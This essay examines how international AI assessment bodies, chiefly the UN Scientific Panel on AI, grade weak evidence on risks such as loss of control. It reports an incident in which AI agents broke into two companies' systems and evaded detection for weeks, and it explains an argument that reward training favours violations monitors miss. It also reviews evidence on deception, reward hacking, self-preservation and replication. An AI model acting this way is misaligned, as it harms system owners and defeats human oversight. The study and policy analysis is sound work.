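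Agreement is also high, provided that "violate" means only that an agent did something its instructions forbade. Moody objects to the word "rogue" but accepts that the events took place. Critics dispute why the agents acted as they did and who was to blame. The claim therefore has both robust evidence and high agreement, and an assessor could give it very high confidence or state it as a fact. Because the claim is only that agents sometimes violate instructions, a few well-documented cases are enough to support it. Claims about how often they do so in everyday use are separate and have much weaker evidence.

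No severe loss of human control has happened, so the evidence that more capable agents will cause one consists of laboratory behaviour, smaller incidents, trends in capability and theoretical arguments about training. Assessors have to extrapolate from these to systems that don't exist yet. Experts' views range from "implausible" to "likely". On the grid, the claim has limited evidence and low agreement, the only combination that can't be given a confidence level or a probability under the guidance note.

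A numerical probability for the first claim would have a clear meaning, because researchers could run a chosen model on a chosen task 1,000 times and count the violations. The second claim describes a future event that nobody can repeat and that depends partly on how people respond to the warning. It also doesn't specify how capable the agents would be, by what date, or how much damage counts as severe. Surveys of experts give percentages, but the respondents have no past cases to learn from.

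Breaking the claim into parts doesn't rescue the number. Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that could cost people control of an agent. It must have a misaligned goal, be capable of pursuing that goal and work in an environment that doesn't prevent this. If all three are necessary and together sufficient, the probability is

P(goal) × P(capability, given the goal) × P(environment, given both)

If experts can only place each of the three factors between 10% and 90%, the product lies between 0.1% and 73%, a range that runs from "exceptionally unlikely" to "likely" on the IPCC's scale. Narrowing each factor to between 30% and 70% still leaves a range of about 3% to 34%.

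Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to cover unlikely outcomes with very large consequences, in words if they have no numbers, and to rate causes and effects separately. So an assessor could still report severe loss of control as a concern with limited evidence and low agreement, and then grade each of the three conditions. The evidence that agents can acquire goals their developers didn't want is much better than the evidence about what a far more capable agent could do.

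### What the Panel says it cannot conclude

The Panel lists seven examples of subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity across the economy. Studies show that AI helps people with particular tasks, but nobody knows whether these gains will raise productivity overall. Conservative forecasts have AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others have it making the whole economy 5–7% larger. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. The Panel also cites an exercise in which economists and other experts gave forecasts. Most of their disagreement remained even when they assumed the same pace of AI progress, so better forecasts of the technology alone would not resolve it.

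In its main text, the Panel describes 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to American productivity growth by 2030, but in a footnote it describes the same figure as total productivity growth. These descriptions are inconsistent, because productivity would grow somewhat without AI.

The list also includes effects on jobs. Economies have created new jobs before, but those jobs were not always good or open to everyone. People early in their careers may be exposed. Companies also exaggerate what their AI can do, including when they announce layoffs, which makes the headline numbers hard to trust.

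The entry on chemical and biological misuse by people outside governments illustrates partial knowledge. According to the Panel, studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but the extent of the risk and the conditions in which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. In IPCC terms, the Panel knows the direction of the effect but not its size. A summary that quotes only one of these findings would mislead readers.

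The Panel has counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence of whether they work. Some have no way of measuring results, and others measure only inputs, which could include the number of officials who attended a training course. The remaining gaps concern the environment, the global supply chain for AI, and the long-term effects on individuals and society. For long-term effects, researchers have data from single points in time but no record of how harm or benefit builds up over the years.

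Some of these gaps would be far easier to close than others. Companies could supply much of the missing data on energy and water within a year if they reported it in a standard form. Economists will have to wait for the labour-market data. Researchers can't ethically test whether a novice with a chatbot could start a pandemic, so they will have to rely on safer tests and argue about how well these represent the real task.

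Loss of control is not on the list. The Panel calls the entries examples, so the omission doesn't mean that it considers the question settled. But a reader who used the list to find where the evidence is thin would miss the risk with perhaps the least agreement.

### Reasoning from one incident

The Panel addressed that uncertainty in its September brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of both companies' systems without a human directing the individual steps. According to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), there were 1,200 agents, and they passed their work to two later generations of agents, which went undetected for weeks.

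The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes the fairly narrow claim that capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they do. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI eventually stopped the activity, but the Panel argues that this doesn't show people will keep control of more capable agents. It treats future trajectories separately from the incident and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The brief, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, says that "[n]o reliable estimate" of the likelihood of the worst outcomes is available, which is close to what the IPCC's rules would require.

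The Panel was less careful in the press release, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), where it says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". To support so general a claim, the Panel would need evidence about safeguards at many companies, including those where nothing went wrong. The Panel also points out that the uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the traditional model is unravelling.

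One event can prove that something is possible outside the laboratory, but it is weak evidence of how often it will happen. If a complete record of such breaches over some period contained exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average would run from about 0.03 to 5.6 breaches per period, a range of more than 200-fold. The actual record is incomplete. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* raises the possibility that OpenAI disclosed the breach only because the police were already investigating, and asks how many similar events nobody has heard about. That question is reasonable because, according to Moody, OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki incident for many months before it became public.

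One incident is also weak evidence about causes. The Panel suspects that current training methods are partly to blame. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a theoretical reason to take this seriously. Imagine an agent that earns a reward *R* for completing a task and pays a penalty *F* if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. If breaking the rule raises the chance of success by *g*, and the monitor catches a fraction *d* of violations, then training favours breaking the rule whenever

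*g* × *R* > *d* × *F*

An agent might earn a reward of 10 for success, raise its chance of success by 50 percentage points by breaking a rule, and incur a penalty of 30 if caught. A monitor that catches 20% of violations is then good enough, because the expected penalty of 6 exceeds the expected gain of 5. But if further training teaches the agent to avoid the monitor, and the monitor catches only 10% of violations, the expected penalty falls to 3, which is less than the expected gain. Baum also argues that separate training in good behaviour may not help if the agent can tell which kind of training it is in, since it can learn to follow the rules only during the good-behaviour training.

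This argument shows that reward training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so at OpenAI, where the numbers in the inequality are unknown. The economist Acemoglu also blames training, but he emphasises that companies optimise whole models for poor measures such as user approval and benchmark scores. He would use simpler measures that are harder to cheat and confine models to well-defined fields such as legal work. The two diagnoses are compatible, and developers can test both.

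Tucker and colleagues question why the Panel chose this case for its first brief and why it treated the breach as a problem of agents. In their view, the system did what its makers had built it to do. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so a harmful shortcut was the logical route. They would start from the company's legal liability, which would justify action without relying on contested catastrophe scenarios. The Panel discusses liability, but warns that it is difficult to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm. The critics are right that governments can penalise careless security without settling whether AI might escape human control. But the Panel was asking whether the next generation of agents will be harder to stop, and a court ruling on this breach would not answer that.

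Others thought the incident deserved all the attention it got. In *Ajeya Cotra*, Patel (2026) interviewed Cotra, one of the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, under the headline "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Analysts told Semafor that the agents' coordination significantly increased the risk of AI escaping control, though a past incident changes estimates of the risk more than the risk itself. Both reactions came before the brief and concern the event, so they do not endorse the Panel's reasoning. The Panel also relied partly on the investigation that Cotra co-wrote.

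### The dispute over what AI is

In July, critics had already accused the Panel of leaving people out of its definition of AI. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares that definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped the references to human-defined objectives and to design, and referred instead to "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the idea that people design the autonomy. The Panel's definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning design or objectives, and adds that modern systems learn from "experience represented by data".

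Salvaggio argues that this wording ignores where AI comes from, and that governments will repeat this omission in their policies because they use UN documents as a reference. Salvaggio also considers equating data with experience a political choice, because the comparison makes software sound alive and suits both companies that boast of their systems' power and campaigners who fear it.

Part of the change has a technical reason. A system trained on examples can end up pursuing an objective that nobody wrote down, so "human-defined" would exclude the behaviour that worries safety researchers. That doesn't explain why the Panel left out objectives entirely, or why it left out the people who choose the training data and decide what the system may do. The rest of the report is less one-sided than the definition. The Panel writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and that private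 firms make many of the decisions about data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio quotes a similar line, which names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, but thinks that much of the report undermines it.

By September the Panel was somewhat more explicit. In the brief, it explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel then fails to follow its own warning, for instance when it compares the agents' written reasoning to what psychologists call motivated reasoning.

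The definition of AI also affects how readers should interpret the findings. Salvaggio observes that the harms in the report come mostly from language models and the benefits from other kinds of AI. The Panel distinguishes general-purpose systems from those built for one task, but a sentence about what "AI" can do may still refer to a chatbot or to a program that screens eyes for disease. Readers would need to know which kind of system a finding covers before a confidence level could tell them much.

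## Whether the evidence is sufficient for an international assessment body

Careful wording can show readers how weak a finding is, but some critics doubt that an official body should issue findings about advanced AI at all. Their argument, assembled from several writers, runs as follows:

1. An authoritative scientific assessment needs a mature literature in which findings build on one another.
2. Research on the risks of advanced AI is not such a literature.
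3. A body that assesses it anyway will fill the gaps with its members' opinions.
4. Governments and the public will then mistake those opinions for science.

The critics were first responding to *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), which called for a body inspired by the IPCC days before the Bletchley summit. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman argued that such a panel would avoid conflicts of interest if it did no research of its own, proposed no policies, and was run by computer scientists instead of diplomats. Two of the proposal's seven authors, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, were running AI companies at the time.

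### The case against an "IPCC for AI"

James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wrote *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* just after the summit. It repeats three common charges against the IPCC: that its reports stress risks and play down uncertainty and good news, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments fill author teams with people who share their ideology. Broughel also fears that an AI panel could end up approving models before companies may sell them.

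These charges concern a body with hundreds of thousands of papers to draw on, so if they are right, more research on AI would not fix the problem. The fear of licensing doesn't fit what governments later built, since neither the *International AI Safety Report* nor the UN Panel can block a model. The institute's deeper objection is to regulation. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, Jessica Melugin said that global regulation was unlikely to be the solution whether or not AI poses an existential threat, so evidence about the threat would not answer her objection.

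Critics also disagree about the direction of the IPCC's errors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) records a workshop whose participants thought the IPCC's reports had understated the pace of climate change, and that its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. They expected AI companies to push an AI panel the same way. The dispute matters for how such a panel is designed. If governments had to approve the text, some would probably press for milder findings, whereas a panel made up mostly of people who study catastrophe would be more likely to exaggerate, as Broughel fears.

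A Fox News opinion article from late 2023 predicts that China and the European Union would use their seats on a global panel to favour their own companies. It also invokes the "knowledge problem", usually credited to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge about a new technology is scattered among engineers, users and entrepreneurs, and no small group can gather it all. Rivalry between governments is a good reason to keep national delegates away from the text, as both AI bodies have done. The knowledge problem is a strong objection to planning an industry. It is a weaker objection to assessment, because assessors only have to report what researchers have found and can admit that companies know more, but it carries more weight when they make forecasts.

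Spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) addresses the worry about opinion more directly. It argues that experts make some of the most misleading claims about AI, although supporters of a panel hoped they would calm ill-informed politicians. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from almost nothing to 99%, and these can't all be well founded. This is a serious objection to a body that polls its members, but less so to one that requires them to show their evidence.

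Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, raised a milder version of this concern in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). They warned that a commission on advanced AI would face "significant scientific challenges given the limited scientific research" and would have to resist politicisation, but they still listed it among four institutions worth exploring.

### Whether an assessment needs a mature literature

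The usual reply to sceptics is that the IPCC didn't have a mature literature either. Its first report had only about 1,000 publications to draw on, and *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* notes that seven years passed between its founding and its cautious statement about human influence on the climate. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, adds that climate scientists disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort. These facts refute the simplest form of the sceptics' premise, because they show that a body can do useful work for years before it can answer its main question.

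But the comparison with the IPCC is weaker than it seems. Early climate studies were few but built on earlier work, while most research on AI risk does not. Years of meetings will settle a dispute only if new evidence can show who is right. The IPCC was also unusually successful. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that similar efforts have since failed to gain the same traction, so the IPCC's rise from a weak start is little evidence of the next body's chances.

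AI assessors may also have less time. According to the OECD article, it took nearly a decade to launch the IPCC and two more years to produce its first report. The article contrasts this with predictions industry insiders had made by late 2024 that human-level AI could arrive in three years. If those predictions are roughly right, an AI body won't have seven years to reach its first firm conclusion.

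### Mapping ignorance and prompting research

Some supporters give the body a more modest job. The OECD article suggests that consensus could be as simple as agreement on what nobody knows. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) took much the same approach. In many cases it described the state of knowledge without giving a confident view, because scientists had not yet reached a consensus.

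Agreement on a method can also help when experts dispute the answer. Bommasani's example is the release of models that anyone can download. Experts disagree about how dangerous this is, but they broadly agree that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what already exists. Researchers who accept that measure know to compare a person using the model with a person using a search engine.

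A list of unknowns is useful only if it shows which ones would change a decision if resolved. "More research is needed" is true of every subject, and a company that wants to avoid regulation can quote it as easily as a scientist can. Being frank about unknowns also doesn't show that an assessment body's claims deserve authority.

The interim report also expressed the hope that naming gaps would be "a spur to further research". There are precedents. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who found that early predictions of global warming and ozone loss motivated scientists to check for damage.

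The record for AI is less clear. The number of safety papers in Silva's count was growing well before any international assessment came out, and little of the growth has been in research on dangerous capabilities and control. Assessment bodies have little power to change this. The UN Panel's mandate covers synthesising existing research but not funding more. AI researchers also give surveys and meta-analyses less prestige than new findings, as Bommasani notes, so few have a career incentive to connect scattered results. Other gaps will remain however many researchers take an interest, because companies own the data.

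### Sufficient for some claims

Supporters' better reply is that the same literature can be sufficient for one claim and far too weak for another. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but uneven overall.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, applied this approach to the most disputed risk. They chose eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control and reviewed 19 studies that tested for them. Three of the authors independently rated whether each test measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. They classed a study as "speculative" if it had a serious failing on any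 of these points, whatever its result. Studies with mostly moderate doubts could support a verdict that a property was weakly plausible or weakly implausible, and only studies with mostly good ratings could support a stronger verdict.

| Property | Meaning | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to reach a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well without doing what the designers wanted | Weakly plausible |
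| Agency | Pursuing complex goals with little supervision | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown or replacement | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself to other computers without help | Speculative |
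| Situational awareness | Knowing its own circumstances and acting on them | Weakly implausible |

These terms describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not probabilities. "Weakly plausible" means that some evidence supports the claim but has significant flaws. Deception had the broadest support, including several independent demonstrations. The only two studies of replication had conflicting results. No study gave strong evidence that its result would carry over to real use.

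The verdict on situational awareness is the least secure. Stricter scoring changed it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible". This is partly because the tests can't distinguish a model's knowledge of itself from facts it has memorised. The verdict also fits badly with the UN Panel's finding that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests, though Uuk and colleagues covered only systems available up to mid-2025.

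Uuk and colleagues conclude overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible", but this does not fit their summary, which describes the eight properties as necessary for loss of control. If all eight are necessary, loss of control can be no more plausible than the least plausible property, so it would be weakly implausible. They acknowledge that they did not model how the properties combine.

Even with these flaws, the study counts against the claim that assessors of a weak literature can only present opinion as science. Every rating involved judgement, but readers can see the rules and dispute the results. The study also raises a problem with waiting for better evidence, which may never exist for the most dangerous properties because a realistic test might itself be irresponsible. Uuk and colleagues therefore want regulators to adjust what they expect of the evidence for different kinds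 of risk. That is reasonable up to a point, but if a test is too dangerous to run, nobody can use it to refute a claim about the risk either.

Even when a body grades each claim separately, people can still trust its weaker claims because they trust its stronger ones. A minister who has learned to trust its findings on fraud will probably also trust its statements about loss of control, especially once news reports have dropped the grades. The claims for which governments most need an international body are also mostly the ones with the weakest evidence.

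### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do before researchers settle these questions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes this evidence dilemma from the first full *International AI Safety Report* and uses it as a starting point for state policy. Acting too late is harder to correct than acting too soon. Lawmakers can repeal an unnecessary rule, although companies will have lost money and some people will have waited longer for a useful product. They cannot reverse the deaths from a pandemic that an earlier rule might have prevented.

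A simple calculation shows why one standard of evidence can't suit every measure. Suppose a measure costs *C*, the harm would cost *H*, and the measure would prevent a fraction *e* of the harm. On average, the measure is worth its cost if the probability of the harm, *p*, satisfies

*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *H*)

A measure that prevents half of a 1,000-unit harm is worth taking if the probability of the harm is above 0.2% when the measure costs 1 unit, or above 20% when it costs 100. Experts who can place the probability only between 3% and 34% therefore know enough to recommend the cheap measure but not the expensive one.

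The formula can mislead because, if the imagined harm is large enough, a tiny and invented probability will justify almost anything. It also leaves out the option of waiting a year to learn more, which is attractive when good evidence is coming and the danger is not yet close. Casper and colleagues quote an objection from *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them.

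*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, takes the opposite view. Under the precautionary principle in international law, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Small island states made a similar argument in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, when the science was less settled than it is now. But it is difficult to establish that AI poses such a threat. The paper relies on the large number of leading experts who are worried, the kind of evidence Spiked distrusts. The principle also doesn't determine which measure a government should choose.

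### What standard policy should require

Politicians have turned this into a dispute about "evidence-based AI policy". When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, he said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that the existing evidence is biased and that a government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore keep neglecting the dangers this evidence neglects.

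AI companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Companies also employ or fund many of the researchers. Effects on society are harder to measure than test scores. A good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch. At the 95% confidence level, nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28%, so the record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

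Casper and colleagues also recall that companies called for more proof to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a call for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence on AI is adequate. By the mid-1960s, the tobacco industry was denying strong evidence that smoking kills, whereas the evidence on loss of control looks weak even to researchers who take the danger seriously.

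Their most useful idea is the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. A lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces information. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which less burdensome measures need less evidence.

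They list 15 such process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, while Britain, Canada and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI. Such rules also change what companies are willing to write down. Lawyers advise firms not to record dangers, because an engineer's email can cause a firm to lose a lawsuit. A firm that voluntarily keeps careful records is therefore at a disadvantage, which requiring every firm to keep them would remove.

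Casper and colleagues downplay how much effort process rules can require. Registering a model takes little more than paperwork, but a thorough independent assessment could take months of skilled work. Process rules help assessors only if someone outside the company and the regulator can see the results.

In a 2024 statement, Rishi Bommasani and others asked that risks meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues called the statement's milestones unworkably vague and complained that five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to industry. In a later article in *Science*, Bommasani's group moved closer to the position of Casper and colleagues, asking governments to speed up evidence gathering by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more, monitoring harm and protecting independent researchers.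 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise holds that well-designed policy can accelerate scientific understanding. Both camps would therefore begin with rules that produce information, but they still differ over how much proof to demand before governments restrict what companies may build or sell.

The *Science* group also wants governments to help scientists form a consensus. They say in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* that a consensus would be valuable even if it covered only "areas of uncertainty or immaturity". Health officials already have a standard system for rating evidence, called GRADE. Bommasani suggests that AI researchers start with narrow technical questions, such as which tests are trustworthy enough for a law to require.

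By November 2026 some of the same people were putting more weight on defences that work under many forecasts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They want a broad range of defences centred on societal resilience. This eases the evidence dilemma, since many such defences are worth having whatever the probability of catastrophe, as with secure hospital software, which also keeps out human hackers.

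Kapoor and colleagues still ask for evidence, and they are founding a research organisation that will, among other things, measure how close AI is to automating AI research. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume this automation. In the team's first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. The team expects to repeat the test regularly, so Kapoor and Narayanan are now collecting some of the data that would make forecasts less speculative.

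Resilience helps a society recover from a fraud wave or a cyberattack, but Uuk and colleagues warn that people might be unable to detect or recover from the most severe loss of control. Resilience also costs money, and a government deciding whether to spend more on hospitals or on power grids needs someone to compare the risks.

### Speed against review

To inform such decisions, assessors have to publish while the evidence is still current, which leaves less time for checking. Oweke writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) takes about half as long as the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues put the IPCC's cycle at five to seven years, slightly shorter than Oweke does.

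| Product | Time taken | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment | Six to seven years | Experts and governments review drafts, and governments approve the summary line by line |
| IPBES assessment | Three years | Governments review drafts and approve the summary, typically in less detail |
| *International AI Safety Report* | About a year | Specialists, companies, civil society and government nominees comment, and the writers decide |
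| UN Panel's annual report | A year, but about three months for the first | Members may consult outside experts informally |
| UN Panel's thematic briefs | As needed | Less scientific scrutiny than the annual report |

Neither of the slower cycles would work for AI capabilities, which can change radically in three years. Even the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was somewhat out of date when it appeared in February, because it used evidence published before December 2025. Findings on subjects that change more slowly, such as how hospitals adopt software or how courts assign liability, might well remain current through a three-year cycle.

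A body that publishes quickly risks reporting findings that are later overturned, as the reversal over how to fix emergent misalignment showed. But it can also correct itself sooner, if it revisits its earlier claims. Useful review doesn't have to take years. The UN Panel could send each brief to a dozen outside specialists for two weeks, publish their comments, and state in the next annual report which of the brief's findings still hold.

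IPBES includes indigenous and local knowledge and grey literature in its assessments, an approach that would suit evidence about AI from places with few journals. Pouget and colleagues report that IPBES's flexibility has made it somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy, so a body that copies the practice would need clear rules for judging such material.

### Two tracks, as proposed and as built

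Pouget and colleagues argued in August 2024 that no single body could be fast, rigorous, broad and politically accepted at once. Their paper grew out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Including more governments slows the work. A narrow focus on danger loses the support of countries that care more about AI's benefits. Ireland's representative had already complained that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative". Relying only on peer-reviewed papers excludes the newest data, which companies hold.

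They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments helping to write it, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrow one on advanced AI at least once a year, hosted permanently by a body outside the UN. The candidate hosts were the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council (a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies). Each had drawbacks. The OECD, for example, had the strongest record of similar work but was unlikely to be able to include China as an equal partner.

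The narrow track exists more or less as proposed, in the form of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN track turned out quite differently. The Panel has the proposed broad scope, but it works to an annual deadline and governments don't approve its findings. Oweke's account of the negotiations explains why. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and the negotiations produced a second expert body instead of a political one.

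Pouget and colleagues had warned against a scientist-led UN process because they thought it might dilute the material on AI risk without gaining the legitimacy that governments could lend. The worry about dilution looks overstated so far, since the Panel devoted its first brief to loss of control. Their concern about legitimacy is stronger, since no government has had to agree to any of the Panel's findings. Some governments may not want to be associated with the Panel. Bommasani wrote in 2025 that the Panel's role might be in jeopardy after President Trump's remarks at the UN that September.

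Still, the political track might have produced nothing by now. A panel appointed in February 2026 and working at IPBES's pace would publish its first assessment in 2029. Governments that could not agree on the Panel's rules of procedure would probably have struggled to agree on text about the Chinese or American AI industry.

The two bodies are also less coordinated than the proposal intended. Pouget and colleagues suggested a formal agreement, observer seats and some shared experts, and warned the UN against relying too heavily on the other report. In practice, the bodies are linked mainly by the people who serve on both. The paper also recommended trusted intermediaries who would collect company data, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to scientists. METR's part in investigating the OpenAI incident came close to this, but it covered only one case and had the company's cooperation.

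The General Assembly could give the Panel's reports more political weight without slowing the Panel down. The UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, lets governments comment on its drafts but not approve them, and the Assembly then acknowledges its reports in a resolution. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits. But the resolution is the easy part to copy. If the Assembly passed one after each annual report, governments would have a regular occasion to state which findings they accept, and the Panel's members would keep full control of the text.
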